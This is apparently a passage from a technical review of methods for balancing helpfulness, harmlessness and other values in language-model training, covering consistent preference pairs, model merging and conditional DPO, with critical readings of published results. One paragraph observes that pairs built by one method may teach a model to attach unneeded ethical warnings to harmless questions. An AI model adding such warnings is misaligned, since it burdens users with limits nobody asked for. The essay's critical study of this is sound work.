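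The sign of the covariance can change as the policy changes. If the model had started with 50% refusals, 10% careful help and 40% sloppy help, the covariance would be +0.185 and the same pair would make it safer. Consistent pairs may therefore improve a careless model on both values but make a very cautious one somewhat less harmless.

Lu and Jiang's experiments also complicate the claim that the problem lies in the data. They trained small models on accuracy, conciseness and clarity, using nine existing ways of combining the rewards, and tested them on mathematics problems. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, eight of the nine improved conciseness and clarity but lowered accuracy, and the ninth failed to learn. That supports the view that changing the algorithm is often not enough. But on Qwen3-1.7B, with the same training procedure, seven of the nine improved all three values, so the conflict depended on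 the model as well as the rewards. Lu and Jiang's own algorithm raises a value's weight when its covariance drops too low. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it reached a final accuracy of 0.435, compared with 0.358 for a plain weighted sum. A better algorithm can therefore partly solve the problem, at least in reinforcement learning, where the model keeps generating new answers.

### Selecting consistent pairs from existing data

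Xu and colleagues also tested selection directly. They started from a Llama 3 model trained on examples to follow instructions (the SFT model, for supervised fine-tuning) and trained it for harmlessness with DPO on 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. They used the resulting model to score the harmlessness of both answers in each pair of a helpfulness dataset, treating the recorded choice as the more helpful answer. They counted a pair as consistent if the chosen answer also scored higher on harmlessness. Finally, they trained the harmless model further on all the helpfulness pairs, only the conflicting ones, or only the consistent ones.

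| Helpfulness data | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (harmless model) | 90.38 | 35.90 |
| All pairs | 56.53 | 72.29 |
| Conflicting pairs only | 43.12 | 74.12 |
| Consistent pairs only | 90.96 | 43.35 |

Xu and colleagues measured the harmless rate by giving models harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark and checking the answers with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier. For the win rate over the SFT model, GPT-4o compared answers to AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Because the two measures use different prompts, a model could in principle do very well on both by refusing the harmful requests and helping with the rest. The harmless rate therefore didn't have to fall from 90.38 to 56.53 for the model to become more helpful. It fell because helpfulness training also made the model help with requests that the developer wanted it to refuse.

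Training on consistent pairs prevented the spillover but raised the win rate by only 7.45 points, about a fifth of the 36.39 points gained from the full dataset. At 43.35%, the model still lost to the SFT model more often than it won. The 0.58-point rise in the harmless rate is not good evidence of improvement. Most of the reported rates fit a test of 520 requests, and on a test of that size the rise amounts to three answers.

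Xu and colleagues give two explanations for the weak helpfulness. In a preprint of the same work, *Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2025), they suggest that selection discards information about how to be helpful. In the published version, they suggest that the consistent subset may have been too small. Training on only the conflicting pairs produced at least as much helpfulness as training on the whole dataset, which favours the first explanation. But size could still matter if the consistent subset was much smaller than the conflicting one, and neither version gives their sizes. Training on a random subset as large as the consistent one would have settled the question.

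The harmlessness scoring may also have contributed. The implicit reward is high for answers that harmlessness training had made more likely. Selecting pairs by that reward favours preferences the model has already moved towards, so further training on those pairs may change it relatively little.

The paper's main text says the helpfulness data came from UltraFeedback, but the appendix names HelpSteer2. UltraFeedback is almost certainly right, because the results for the full dataset exactly match the paper's later UltraFeedback results and not its HelpSteer2 results. The conflict rate for HelpSteer2 also differs between the two versions of the paper. In the preprint, 40% of chosen answers fail to beat the rejected ones on harmlessness, while in the published version, 60% of pairs fail the consistency test.

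### Building new consistent pairs

If a dataset has too few useful consistent pairs, a developer can make more. Xu and colleagues call their method Reward Consistency Sampling (RCS), and it works as follows:

1. Take each prompt in the dataset and have the SFT model write eight new answers. With the original chosen and rejected answers, this gives ten candidates.
2. Score every candidate on every value, by default with implicit reward models from DPO.
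3. Compare all 45 pairs of candidates and discard those in which neither answer wins on every value.
4. From the rest, pick the pair with the largest gap on the value that the model is about to learn. (When training on all values at once, pick the largest weighted gap.)
5. Train on the new pairs with DPO or another preference method.

Step 3 keeps the pairs consistent, and step 4 strengthens the training signal. Choosing the largest gap also helps exclude near-ties, which the sign test alone can't do, but only for the value being trained.

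In the sequential experiments, Xu and colleagues again trained for harmlessness first and helpfulness second. They compared RCS with the original pairs, a mixture of harmlessness and helpfulness pairs, and RSDPO-W, which also samples new answers but pairs the answer with the highest average score with the lowest-scoring one, whether or not the values agree. Each cell gives the harmless rate and then the helpfulness win rate.

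| Training pairs | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.53 / 72.29 | 71.24 / 60.24 |
| Mixed | 76.53 / 63.72 | 83.26 / 52.09 |
| RSDPO-W | 74.57 / 66.88 | 80.76 / 55.40 |
| RCS | 84.42 / 71.13 | 84.15 / 62.85 |

On UltraFeedback, RCS kept almost all the helpfulness of the original pairs and lost 6 points of harmlessness instead of 34. On HelpSteer2, it beat the original pairs on both measures. Training for helpfulness first made little difference, with scores of 85.38 and 72.43. RCS did much better than selection alone, which suggests that consistent pairs can teach helpfulness well if the developer is free to choose the answers.

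RCS still lowered the harmless rate from 90.38 to about 84 on both datasets, even though every training pair was consistent according to the reward models. The drop could come from errors in those models or from a shift from refusals to careful help, as in the three-answer example.

Xu and colleagues also added a third stage of training, for truthfulness. One model had learned helpfulness from ordinary UltraFeedback pairs, which left its harmless rate at 56.53. Training it for truthfulness on RCS pairs raised the rate only to 62.11. A model trained on RCS pairs for both helpfulness and truthfulness reached a harmless rate of 86.34, with a helpfulness win rate of 75.52. Consistent pairs seem to protect harmlessness better than they restore it, so a developer gains most by using them from the start.

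The preprint also reports MODPO results on UltraFeedback, where RCS pairs gave a harmless rate of 65.00 and a win rate of 81.42, compared with 69.42 and 75.03 for the mixed data. The average for RCS is only about one point higher, a far smaller advantage than it had with DPO, so the benefit of better pairs depends on the training algorithm.

### What the consistency rule contributes

New answers and large gaps could improve training even without a consistency rule. Xu and colleagues separated the effects of the two components on HelpSteer2 by removing one at a time.

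| How the pair is chosen | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 71.24 | 60.24 | 65.74 |
| Largest helpfulness gap, no consistency rule | 70.00 | 69.56 | 69.78 |
| Random consistent pair | 86.73 | 55.04 | 70.88 |
| Consistent pair with the largest helpfulness gap | 84.15 | 62.85 | 73.50 |

Adding the consistency rule to the largest-gap method raised the harmless rate by 14 points and lowered the win rate by 7. About half of the total gain in the average, 4.0 of 7.8 points, came without the rule, from sampling new answers and picking clear winners. The rule works as intended, but it doesn't remove the trade-off, so someone who cares mainly about helpfulness would prefer the version without it.

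Dropping one value from the rule in the truthfulness stage produced the same pattern. With all three values in the rule, the harmless rate was 62.11 and the helpfulness win rate was 76.14. These changed to 72.30 and 72.90 without helpfulness, and to 55.19 and 77.90 without harmlessness. Truthfulness barely changed. Choosing which values must agree is therefore another way to set priorities, even without explicit weights.

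A consistent pair can also teach a model something its developer didn't intend. Xu and colleagues illustrate RCS with a software developer's question about how to get the most out of OpenAI's GPT models. The new chosen answer adds advice to respect ethical guidelines and not to generate harmful or illegal content. They present this addition as improving harmlessness, but the question was already harmless, and a model trained on many such pairs may learn to add unnecessary warnings. Neither AdvBench nor the helpfulness win rate measures this directly.

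Another risk is that the best available pair consists of two poor answers. Xu and colleagues tested a filter on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, which writes more poor answers, by accepting only chosen answers with a reward above 0.5. The filter had little overall effect, with the harmless rate going from 80.76 to 79.03 and the win rate from 61.98 to 62.61. Requiring a minimum gap of 0.2 worked slightly better, with a harmless rate of 82.11 and a win rate of 62.36. Using answers written by a larger model helped far more, raising the two rates to 90.38 and 65.09. The quality of the candidate answers seems to matter more than these thresholds.

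### Finding enough pairs, and paying for them

Each additional value makes consistent pairs harder to find. In the preprint, the model wrote eight new answers per prompt. Every prompt had a consistent pair for two values, but 30 prompts had none for three. If that count refers to the 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts used in training, 0.3% of prompts had no consistent pair. The published version adds conciseness as a fourth value and reports that fewer prompts lack a consistent pair as the model writes more answers.

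A calculation in the paper may explain why failures are so rare. If the scores for different values are unrelated, two answers form a consistent pair, in one order or the other, with probability $1/2^{k-1}$ for $k$ values.

| Values | Chance for two random answers | Expected consistent pairs among 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 22.5 |
| 3 | 25% | 11.3 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 5.6 |
| 6 | 3.1% | 1.4 |

If two values ranked ten candidates at random and independently, they would disagree on every pair only when one ranking was the exact reverse of the other, which happens for about one prompt in 3.6 million. With three values, there would be no pair on which all three agree for about 15 prompts in 10,000. Finding 30 such prompts in 10,000 would therefore mean that the three values compete only slightly on these prompts.

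When values strongly conflict, they agree on fewer pairs, though often still enough for training. The helpfulness and harmlessness reward models used by Lee and colleagues ranked only 26% of pairs the same way. At that rate, about 12 of 45 pairs would be consistent.

Filtering an existing dataset is much more limiting, since each prompt has only one pair to accept or reject. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, argue that filtering becomes increasingly impractical as developers add values. In image generation, *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) reports that a strict filter discarded 82% of the training data, and that training on the rest worked less well than a method that kept the conflicting pairs.

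RCS takes longer than filtering because it samples extra answers. For 10,000 prompts on eight H800 GPUs, Xu and colleagues needed 15 minutes to sample the answers and 40 minutes to train, or 1.38 times as long as training alone. This doesn't include training a reward model for the new value. If that took another DPO run of 40 minutes, the total would be closer to 2.4 times. But developers can reuse the data. Xu and colleagues trained a Mistral 7B model on the pairs they had built with Llama 3, and it reached a harmless rate of 70.19 and a win rate of 80.38, compared with 50.96 and 74.16 on the original pairs.

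The new data was also slightly less varied. Self-BLEU, which measures how much the texts in a dataset resemble one another, was 0.932 for the original answers and 0.949 for RCS. RSDPO-W scored 0.955, so the drop in variety probably comes from using model-written answers rather than from the consistency rule.

### Writing an answer that beats both

RCS accepts any two answers on which the values agree, even if both are worse than the originals on some value. Li and colleagues set a stricter target. If answer A wins on one value and answer B on the other, their method, SIPO, looks for a third answer, C, that beats both A and B on both values. It then trains the model to prefer C to A and C to B. The steps are:

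1. Train one model per value with DPO.
2. For each conflicting pair, generate answers at several weightings by combining the models' predictions for each next word.
3. Have the models review each answer and rewrite it in light of the review.
4. Keep an answer only if it scores higher than both originals on every implicit reward, including those of merged models at several weightings. If several pass, use the one with the highest average.
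5. Fine-tune each model on the new pairs, with an extra term in the loss that keeps the new answers likely.

On BeaverTails, the resulting models beat earlier methods by an average of 2.1 points on the helpfulness reward and 3.0 on the harmlessness reward. They also achieved a better frontier on HelpSteer. Removing step 4 hurt results more than removing step 3, and on HelpSteer the models trained without step 4 sometimes did worse than the method SIPO used to generate its answers. Self-written answers are therefore useful only if the developer checks them.

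Li and colleagues also ran SIPO on prompts whose original pairs did not conflict and saw no improvement. This makes it more likely that SIPO works by resolving conflicts, since any general benefit from training on self-written answers should have appeared there too. Adding the original conflicting preferences to the new pairs made the results worse.

The new answers may not all beat both originals. SIPO found a suitable answer for 2,102 of 2,500 conflicting samples from BeaverTails (84%) and for 369 of 582 from HelpSteer. But when Li and colleagues scored the BeaverTails answers with separate, publicly released reward models, the new answers averaged 0.4 lower on helpfulness than the originals that annotators had preferred on that value, though they were much better on harmlessness. By these scores, many of the new answers had apparently passed the filter without being better on both values.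 On HelpSteer, where the values conflict less, the new answers averaged higher on both.

For some requests, such as the one about methamphetamine, no such answer can exist. A perfect filter would find no replacement and leave the prompt out. RCS could still build a pair from it by ranking a clear refusal that includes an explanation above a rude one, or a safe general answer above a vague and risky one. Such pairs improve the quality of whichever kind of answer the model gives, but they don't directly compare a full recipe with a refusal. How often the model complies with these prompts will therefore depend heavily on the starting model and on which gap the developer chooses to maximise.

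## Filtering before merging separately trained models

Training on consistent pairs produces one model with one balance between the values. Merging produces many balances from a few training runs. The developer trains one copy of the starting model on each value, then averages the copies' parameters. If the starting model has parameters $\theta_0$ and the copy trained on value $i$ has parameters $\theta_i$, the merged model is

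$$\theta_w = \theta_0 + \sum_i w_i\,\delta_i, \qquad \delta_i = \theta_i - \theta_0.$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the *update*, the change that training on value $i$ made to the parameters. When the merging weights $w_i$ sum to one, the merged model is a weighted average of the copies. Changing the merging weights requires only arithmetic, with no further training.

The best argument for merging is that it reduces the amount of training needed. As Lee and colleagues explain, the developer trains one model per value instead of one per weighting, so three values need three runs however many weightings people want. The developer can also choose a weighting after seeing how the merged models behave, which is easier than guessing one in advance.

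### One training run per value

It isn't obvious that the average of two good models should be a good model, because a network's output depends on its parameters in a very nonlinear way. For small updates, though, the log-probability of an answer changes roughly in proportion to the update. If the weights sum to one, this gives

$$\log \pi_w(y \mid x) \approx \sum_i w_i \log \pi_i(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the model trained on value $i$. The right-hand side describes the same geometric average of the specialists that multi-objective RLHF aims for, so merging small updates should roughly match it at the same weights. This derivation is the author's own, but Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, give a similar explanation: averaging parameters approximates averaging the models' predictions as long as the parameters stay close together.

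Earlier researchers had averaged models trained by supervised learning. Rame and colleagues averaged copies of a model that were each trained by reinforcement learning on a different reward, and they proposed a test of whether merging works. On every reward, the merged model should score at least as high as the weighted average of the scores of the models it combines, a property they call *linear mode connectivity*. Their merged LLaMA-7B models passed the test on summarization, question answering, movie reviews and general assistance.

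They also compared merging against training a separate model for each of many weightings. They measured the area between each frontier and an ideal point, so lower is better. Merging scored 0.367 against 0.340 on news summaries, and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit summaries, so merging models from two training runs did about as well as doing many runs. But the rewards probably didn't conflict much. The summary rewards measured completeness and factual accuracy, and in the other tasks all the reward models scored whether an answer was adequate.

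Jang and colleagues' method, Personalized Soups, merges models to match a user's preferences on expertise, length and style. They trained six copies of the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu, two for opposite preferences on each dimension. A user picks one preference per dimension, which gives eight possible combinations, and the method averages the weights of the three matching copies. The main baseline was a single model trained on all eight combinations, with the preferences stated in the prompt. GPT-4 preferred the merged models in 53% of the comparisons that had a winner, but human judges preferred them in only 44%.

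Merging was better for adding preferences. When Jang and colleagues added sassy and sarcastic styles, they trained only two new copies of the model, while the prompted model needed retraining on all 16 combinations. GPT-4 chose the merged models' replies 59% of the time. But this experiment also avoided the hardest conflicts, because no one requested a reply that was both friendly and unfriendly, and the method never merged two opposite copies.

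### How averaging fails

The approximation above gets worse as the updates grow. If two models' weights are far apart, their average can land in a region where neither model's training applies, and the merged model may perform worse than the weighted average of its parents' performance. Even without this problem, updates that point in opposite directions partly cancel, so the merged model may lose much of what each parent learned.

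*Merge and Guide* (2025) argues that interference is often mild when developers merge models for different tasks, but that values such as helpfulness and harmlessness conflict by nature, so it recommends looking for a wide frontier of trade-offs instead of one merged model that does everything. However, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, found more serious interference between tasks when they merged a mathematics model with a coding model. As the coding model's share grew, accuracy on a mathematics test fell from about 85% to below 50%, and no mixture matched both original models. They attribute this to the models drifting apart during separate training.

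In November 2025, a team at Hefei University of Technology proposed MVA, a method for handling conflicting values that is designed to make the model updates independent of each other. In March 2026, the team proposed VC-Soup, which is designed to make the updates similar instead.

### Making the updates independent

In MVA, short for Multi-Value Alignment, Xu and colleagues train the values one after another. The first copy gets ordinary DPO training. Each later copy gets the DPO loss plus a penalty for statistical dependence between its update and the earlier ones:

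$$\mathcal{L}_i = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta_0 + \delta_i) + \alpha \sum_{j<i} \mathrm{HSIC}(\delta_i, \delta_j)$$

HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, is small when two sets of numbers are unrelated, and it can detect nonlinear relationships. Using it as the penalty gave better frontiers than a simpler penalty that only pushed the updates to be at right angles to each other. The constant $\alpha$ sets the penalty's strength, but values of 1, 10 and 50 gave similar results.

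MVA also changes the merging step by letting each weight be anything from 0 to 1, so with two values the weights can sum to as much as 2. The developer tries many combinations and uses validation data to discard any that another combination beats. The table shows the results on Anthropic-HH with LLaMA2-7B, scored by one reward model per value.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
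| Starting model | −0.427 | −0.334 |
| Plain merging | −0.140 | 0.098 |
| Merging with larger weights | 0.663 | 0.331 |
| Merging with the penalty | 1.560 | 0.519 |
| Both | 1.660 | 0.606 |

The penalty accounts for most of the improvement. The theory behind it is much weaker than these results. Xu and colleagues assume that the reward on each value is roughly linear near the starting model, then try to prove that independent updates merge better. But in their proof they also assume that a more dependent update does more damage, which is what they need to show.

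The linear assumption actually favours something other than independence. If $g_1$ is the direction that most increases the reward on value 1, merging changes that reward by about

$$w_1\,g_1 \cdot \delta_1 + w_2\,g_1 \cdot \delta_2.$$

The best update for value 2 would make the last term positive, so that training on value 2 also helps value 1. An unrelated update makes that term roughly zero, which is still better than a negative one.

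### Making the updates similar

VC-Soup tries to get that positive term by changing the data. Xu and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. In each value's dataset, keep only the pairs whose Value Consistency score is at least a threshold $\tau$.
2. Train one copy of the starting model on each filtered dataset with ordinary DPO.
3. Merge the copies at many weightings that sum to one, score the results on 50 validation prompts, and keep the models that no other merged model beats.

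On a single pair, two values' DPO gradients oppose each other if the values conflict and point the same way if they agree. VC-Soup infers from this that models trained on consistent pairs will have similar updates. This is plausible but doesn't automatically follow, because the helpfulness and harmlessness datasets contain different prompts, and gradients from different prompts can conflict even if every pair is consistent.

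### Whether the two diagnoses fit together

The two papers define the problem in opposite ways. MVA describes interference as a large positive product of the gradients of two values, whereas VC-Soup describes conflict as a negative product. VC-Soup's definition makes more sense, since a positive product means a small step for one value also helps the other.

The remedies can still be compatible. Suppose two updates each have length 1. If the cosine between them is −0.5, they partly oppose each other; if it is 0, they are at right angles; and if it is 0.8, they are similar.

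| Cosine | Distance between the models | Length of merged update, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Length of merged update, weights 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.73 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 1.90 |

If ordinary training produces opposing updates (first row), MVA makes them independent (second row) and VC-Soup makes them similar (third row), so both reduce cancellation. The table may also explain why only MVA uses larger weights. Averaging two independent updates shortens them by about 30%, which larger weights can undo, while averaging similar updates shortens them very little.

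Some of MVA's results fit this account. Larger weights raised helpfulness by 0.80 without the penalty but by only 0.10 with it, as expected if the unpenalized updates had been cancelling each other. MVA's models were also closer together than ordinary ones, as expected if their updates opposed each other less. But if ordinary updates already have a positive cosine, the two remedies change that cosine in opposite directions, and MVA's models would have to be closer together because their updates are shorter.

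The remedies also differ in the range of trade-offs they allow. Similar updates merge easily because the models have become alike, but merging identical models would offer no choice of trade-off. Independent updates leave more room for different trade-offs. Xu and colleagues report that each of MVA's updates, applied alone, did about as well on its own value as ordinary DPO.

### What filtering adds to merging

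VC-Soup's ablation separates the effects of filtering and merging. It also uses LLaMA2-7B and Anthropic-HH, with 200 test prompts and $\tau = 0.7$ for the filtered versions. The last column, added here, is the sum of the two scores.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −0.269 | −0.518 | −0.787 |
| Helpfulness training | 2.371 | −2.555 | −0.184 |
| Harmlessness training | −1.619 | 1.115 | −0.504 |
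| The two merged | 1.624 | −0.010 | 1.614 |
| Helpfulness training, filtered | 2.095 | 0.116 | 2.211 |
| Harmlessness training, filtered | 1.248 | 0.710 | 1.958 |
| The two filtered models merged (VC-Soup) | 2.199 | 0.568 | 2.767 |

Filtering had a large effect even without merging. It lowered the helpfulness model's helpfulness score by 0.28 points and raised its harmlessness score by 2.67. This filtered model beat the unfiltered merge on both values. Merging the two filtered models then added 0.10 to helpfulness and 0.45 to harmlessness. Filtering and merging together therefore worked best, and Xu and colleagues report that the combination also had the best average when they added honesty as a third value.

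But the ablation doesn't show that filtering makes models easier to merge. Merging without filtering already passed the test of linear mode connectivity at equal weights, since the parent models average only 0.38 on helpfulness and −0.72 on harmlessness. The merged model's sum of 1.614 is at least 1.80 above the weighted average of its parents' sums, whatever weights the merge used. After filtering, this advantage is at most 0.81. Merging therefore helped less after filtering, and the final model improved because the parent models were better.

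The parent models improved because each filtered dataset teaches both values. The filtered harmlessness model, for example, scored 1.248 on helpfulness, compared with −1.619 for the unfiltered one. Filtering also made the two models less specialized. The difference between their scores fell from 3.99 to 0.85 on helpfulness and from 3.67 to 0.59 on harmlessness.

Xu and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied the threshold $\tau$. Raising it moved the frontier outward but made it shorter. This benefits people who want a balanced model, but may not benefit someone who cares almost entirely about harmlessness, since ordinary harmlessness training scored 1.115 and the filtered version only 0.710.

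In a related experiment, they trained one model on the full dataset for one value and merged it with models trained on data for the other value, filtered at different thresholds. Stricter thresholds again gave better frontiers, and gains in harmlessness came with smaller losses in helpfulness. They take this as evidence that consistency improves merging. However, the threshold also changed the quality of one parent model, so a better parent could explain the result just as well.

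The size of VC-Soup's gain over plain merging is also uncertain. VC-Soup scored 0.58 points higher on helpfulness than plain merging, but plain merging's own score differed by about three times that much between two ablations. It was −0.14 in MVA's and 1.62 in VC-Soup's, though both used the same starting model and dataset and nearly the same training settings. Different test prompts or merging weights may explain the difference.

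### The bound on merging loss

VC-Soup's theory concerns the loss that merging adds. For two models with merging weights $w$ and $1-w$, the bound is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_w) \le w\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_1) + (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,w(1-w)\,K\,\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\|^2,$$

where $K$ limits how sharply the loss can curve. The first two terms are the weighted average of the parents' losses, and the last is the most that merging can add. Halving the distance between the models cuts that term to a quarter.

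To derive the bound, Xu and colleagues expand the loss to second order around the starting model. The linear terms cancel, because the merged update is a weighted average of the two updates. The remaining difference between the merged model's loss and the parents' average is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,w(1-w)\,(\theta_1 - \theta_2)^\top H\,(\theta_1 - \theta_2),$$

where the matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. If the loss curves downwards between the two models, like a hill, this difference is positive and merging does harm. If it curves upwards, like a bowl, the difference is negative and merging does better than the parents' average. Distance increases the effect in both cases, but the bound covers only the worst one.

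The ablation looks more like the bowl, in that the merged models scored above their parents' average, but by a smaller margin once filtering had brought the parents closer together. The comparison is rough because the scores are rewards and the bound is about a loss. The bound holds for a smooth loss, but it doesn't explain why VC-Soup worked. It also ignores how good the parents are, so even two untrained copies would have a distance of zero.

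The bound doesn't show that filtering reduces the distance either. Xu and colleagues support that claim with measurements showing that the filtered updates were closer together and had higher cosine similarity than the unfiltered ones across the model's layers.

A smaller dataset could produce some of the same pattern. Filtering removes pairs, so if the number of passes through the data stays the same, the model takes fewer training steps and its parameters probably move less. If both updates were half as long but pointed in the same directions, the distance between them would halve and their cosine wouldn't change. The higher cosine is therefore better evidence for VC-Soup's explanation than the smaller distance is. But updates might start out similar and diverge as training continues, so shorter training could raise the cosine too.

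Xu and colleagues don't report a control trained on a random subset of the same size as the filtered one, or say how many pairs each threshold kept. Their measurements therefore can't show how much of the shorter distance comes from consistency.

Dataset size is a much less likely explanation for the better scores. The starting model scored −0.518 on harmlessness, and full helpfulness training lowered that to −2.555. Stopping partway would normally give a score in between, but the filtered helpfulness model reached 0.116. Similarly, the filtered harmlessness model scored far higher on helpfulness than both the starting model and the fully trained harmlessness model.

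### Training models to be merged

If the problem is that separately trained models become too specialized, another solution is to mix their training data instead of discarding some of it. Kim and colleagues trained one copy on, for example, 70% mathematics and 30% code, and the other on the reverse. The merged models stayed strong on both tasks across a wide range of merging weights. For values, the equivalent would be to include some harmlessness pairs in the helpfulness model's training. This would keep the conflicting pairs that VC-Soup removes, but Kim and colleagues tested mixing only with supervised training on skills and reasoning styles.

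Another option is to train the parts together, as Karouzos and Aletras (2026) do in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*. Their method, LambdaMix, leaves the starting model unchanged and gives each value an adapter, a small set of added parameters. The adapters learn to work in combination because the algorithm repeatedly draws a set of weights, mixes the adapters with those weights, generates answers and updates the adapters using rewards weighted the same way.

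LambdaMix had a larger area under its helpfulness-harmlessness frontier than every merging method tested, on all four models. For Qwen3.5-9B the area was 0.874, compared with 0.776 for the best alternative, a model given the reward weights in its prompt. In a controlled comparison on the same model, varying both the adapter mixture and the reward weights worked better than varying either alone, which supports the idea of training the adapters for the mixtures they will later form. Unlike with Personalized Soups, though, a developer can't add a new value just by training one more copy. Karouzos and Aletras didn't test MVA or VC-Soup, so their results don't show whether joint training beats merging after filtering.

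## The case for keeping conflicting pairs

Filtering out conflicting pairs tends to improve the models near the middle of the frontier, but it also shortens the frontier, so changing the weights has less effect. In a conflicting pair, an annotator had to decide how much of one value to give up for another, and filtering discards that decision. Critics object that a model trained without such pairs never learns to make the trade-off, and that the dataset no longer records how people differ.

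### What only a conflicting pair can teach

In the first section's example, a rater who chooses answer A over answer B must put more than 0.375 of the weight on helpfulness. Suppose that in a second pair, answer C beats answer D by 0.4 on helpfulness and loses by 0.8 on harmlessness. If the same rater chooses D, the weight on helpfulness must also be below 0.667, so the two choices together place it between 0.375 and 0.667. No number of consistent pairs would narrow that range, because every weighting favors the same answer in each of them.

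A model trained only on consistent pairs gets its balance between values from other sources, such as the starting model's tendencies or the developer's rule for picking pairs. This is a drawback if the developer wanted the annotators to set that balance.

Keeping a conflicting pair with only a single label recovers just part of what is lost by discarding it. Zhou and colleagues point out that people may prefer an answer because it is more truthful, more cautious, more polite or just shorter. They argue that if training does not preserve those reasons, the model may learn to satisfy average preferences without learning how to resolve conflicts. The case is therefore strongest for keeping conflicting pairs with a separate score for each value.

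### Adding some of the pairs back

Xu and colleagues, who proposed Reward Consistency, tested a milder policy than strict filtering. They added original pairs that break the rule slightly, with a reward gap between −1 and 0, to the consistent pairs they had built for UltraFeedback. They then trained the harmless model for helpfulness, as in their main experiments.

| Share of inconsistent pairs | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate | Average |
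|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.42 | 71.13 | 77.78 |
| 5% | 83.07 | 71.67 | 77.37 |
| 10% | 82.11 | 73.04 | 77.58 |
| 20% | 75.00 | 74.28 | 74.64 |

Adding the first 10% of conflicting pairs lowered harmlessness by 2.3 points and raised helpfulness by 1.9, a trade many developers would accept. The next 10% lowered harmlessness by another 7.1 points and raised helpfulness by only 1.2. The mixture with 10% still did better on both measures than the full original dataset, which scored 56.53 and 72.29.

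Xu and colleagues suggest that a few inconsistent pairs may teach the model the inherent trade-off. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the added pairs just push the model towards helpfulness. A model that had learned the trade-off should become more helpful on ordinary requests while still refusing the harmful ones in AdvBench, but this model refused fewer of them.

The differences at the low end are also small. If the harmlessness test had 520 requests, as the rates suggest, 10% of inconsistent pairs changed the verdict on a net 12 of them, which could be chance. The drop of 37 requests between 10% and 20% is much less likely to be chance. The test also left out pairs with large negative gaps, so it can't show what happens when a developer keeps severe conflicts.

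In the truthfulness training test described earlier, dropping helpfulness from the rule allowed the training data to include pairs whose chosen answer was more truthful and more harmless but less helpful. This change raised the average of the harmless rate and the helpfulness win rate from 69.1 to 72.6, while dropping harmlessness instead lowered it to 66.5.

The strict rule was therefore not the best choice by this average. The model had already lost much of its harmlessness in earlier training, and conflicting pairs that favoured harmlessness helped restore it. Which value a pair favours seems to matter more than whether the pair conflicts.

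### Training on each value's verdict

A different approach keeps every conflicting pair but tells the model which value each answer won on. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* does this for image generators with a method called MCDPO, short for multi-reward conditional DPO. It works as follows:

1. Compare the two images on each value and record a win, a loss or a tie. The training data had five such verdicts per pair, one from the original human label and four from automatic scorers.
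2. Write the verdicts as words, such as "win tie", and give them to the model alongside the user's prompt.
3. Train the model to prefer the first image under those verdicts. Then reverse the verdicts and train it to prefer the second.
4. When generating an image, ask for a win on every value.

Let $\gamma$ be the list of verdicts, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. Define the conditional margin between answers $a$ and $b$ as

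$$m_\gamma(a,b) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid x,\gamma)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(b \mid x,\gamma)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b \mid x)}.$$

The loss is then two DPO losses, one for each direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MCDPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(m_\gamma(y_w,y_l)\big) + \log\sigma\big(m_{-\gamma}(y_l,y_w)\big)\big]$$

Under verdicts $\gamma$, the ideal model's implicit reward is $\sum_i w_i\gamma_i r_i$. The reward gap for a pair becomes $\sum_i w_i|\Delta_i|$, which is never negative. If two values have gaps of 1.0 and −0.6 and weights of 0.5 each, an ordinary weighted sum gives 0.2 because the gaps partly cancel. MCDPO's sum is 0.8, so the conflict no longer weakens the training signal.

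The main comparison used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the same amount of data for each method, 18% of a public collection of about a million image pairs. The filter kept the 18% of pairs without conflicts and discarded the rest. The averages below are win rates over the starting model on six automatic measures. The last two columns give the results for aesthetic quality and for CLIP, which measures how well the image matches the prompt.

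| Method and data | Average | Aesthetics | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pairs | 66.7 | 62.6 | 60.4 |
| DPO, conflicting pairs only | 59.0 | 57.0 | 56.4 |
| DPO, pairs without conflicts | 78.7 | 84.1 | 62.8 |
| MCDPO, conflicting pairs only | 77.0 | 83.2 | 56.0 |
| MCDPO, random pairs | 81.1 | 91.8 | 57.6 |

In the rows for conflicting pairs, ordinary DPO did poorly, while MCDPO did almost as well as the filter did on clean data. MCDPO also generated good images when asked to win on every value, even though no answer in that training set did so. The conflicting pairs therefore contained useful information that ordinary DPO could not extract.

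MCDPO's 2.4-point lead over the filter is less convincing because it came mostly from aesthetics and another measure used to produce the verdicts. MCDPO led by 3.7 and 0.1 points on the two measures not used in training, and trailed by 5.2 points on CLIP. People ranked MCDPO's images first for 46.5% of 100 prompts, but that comparison didn't include the filter.

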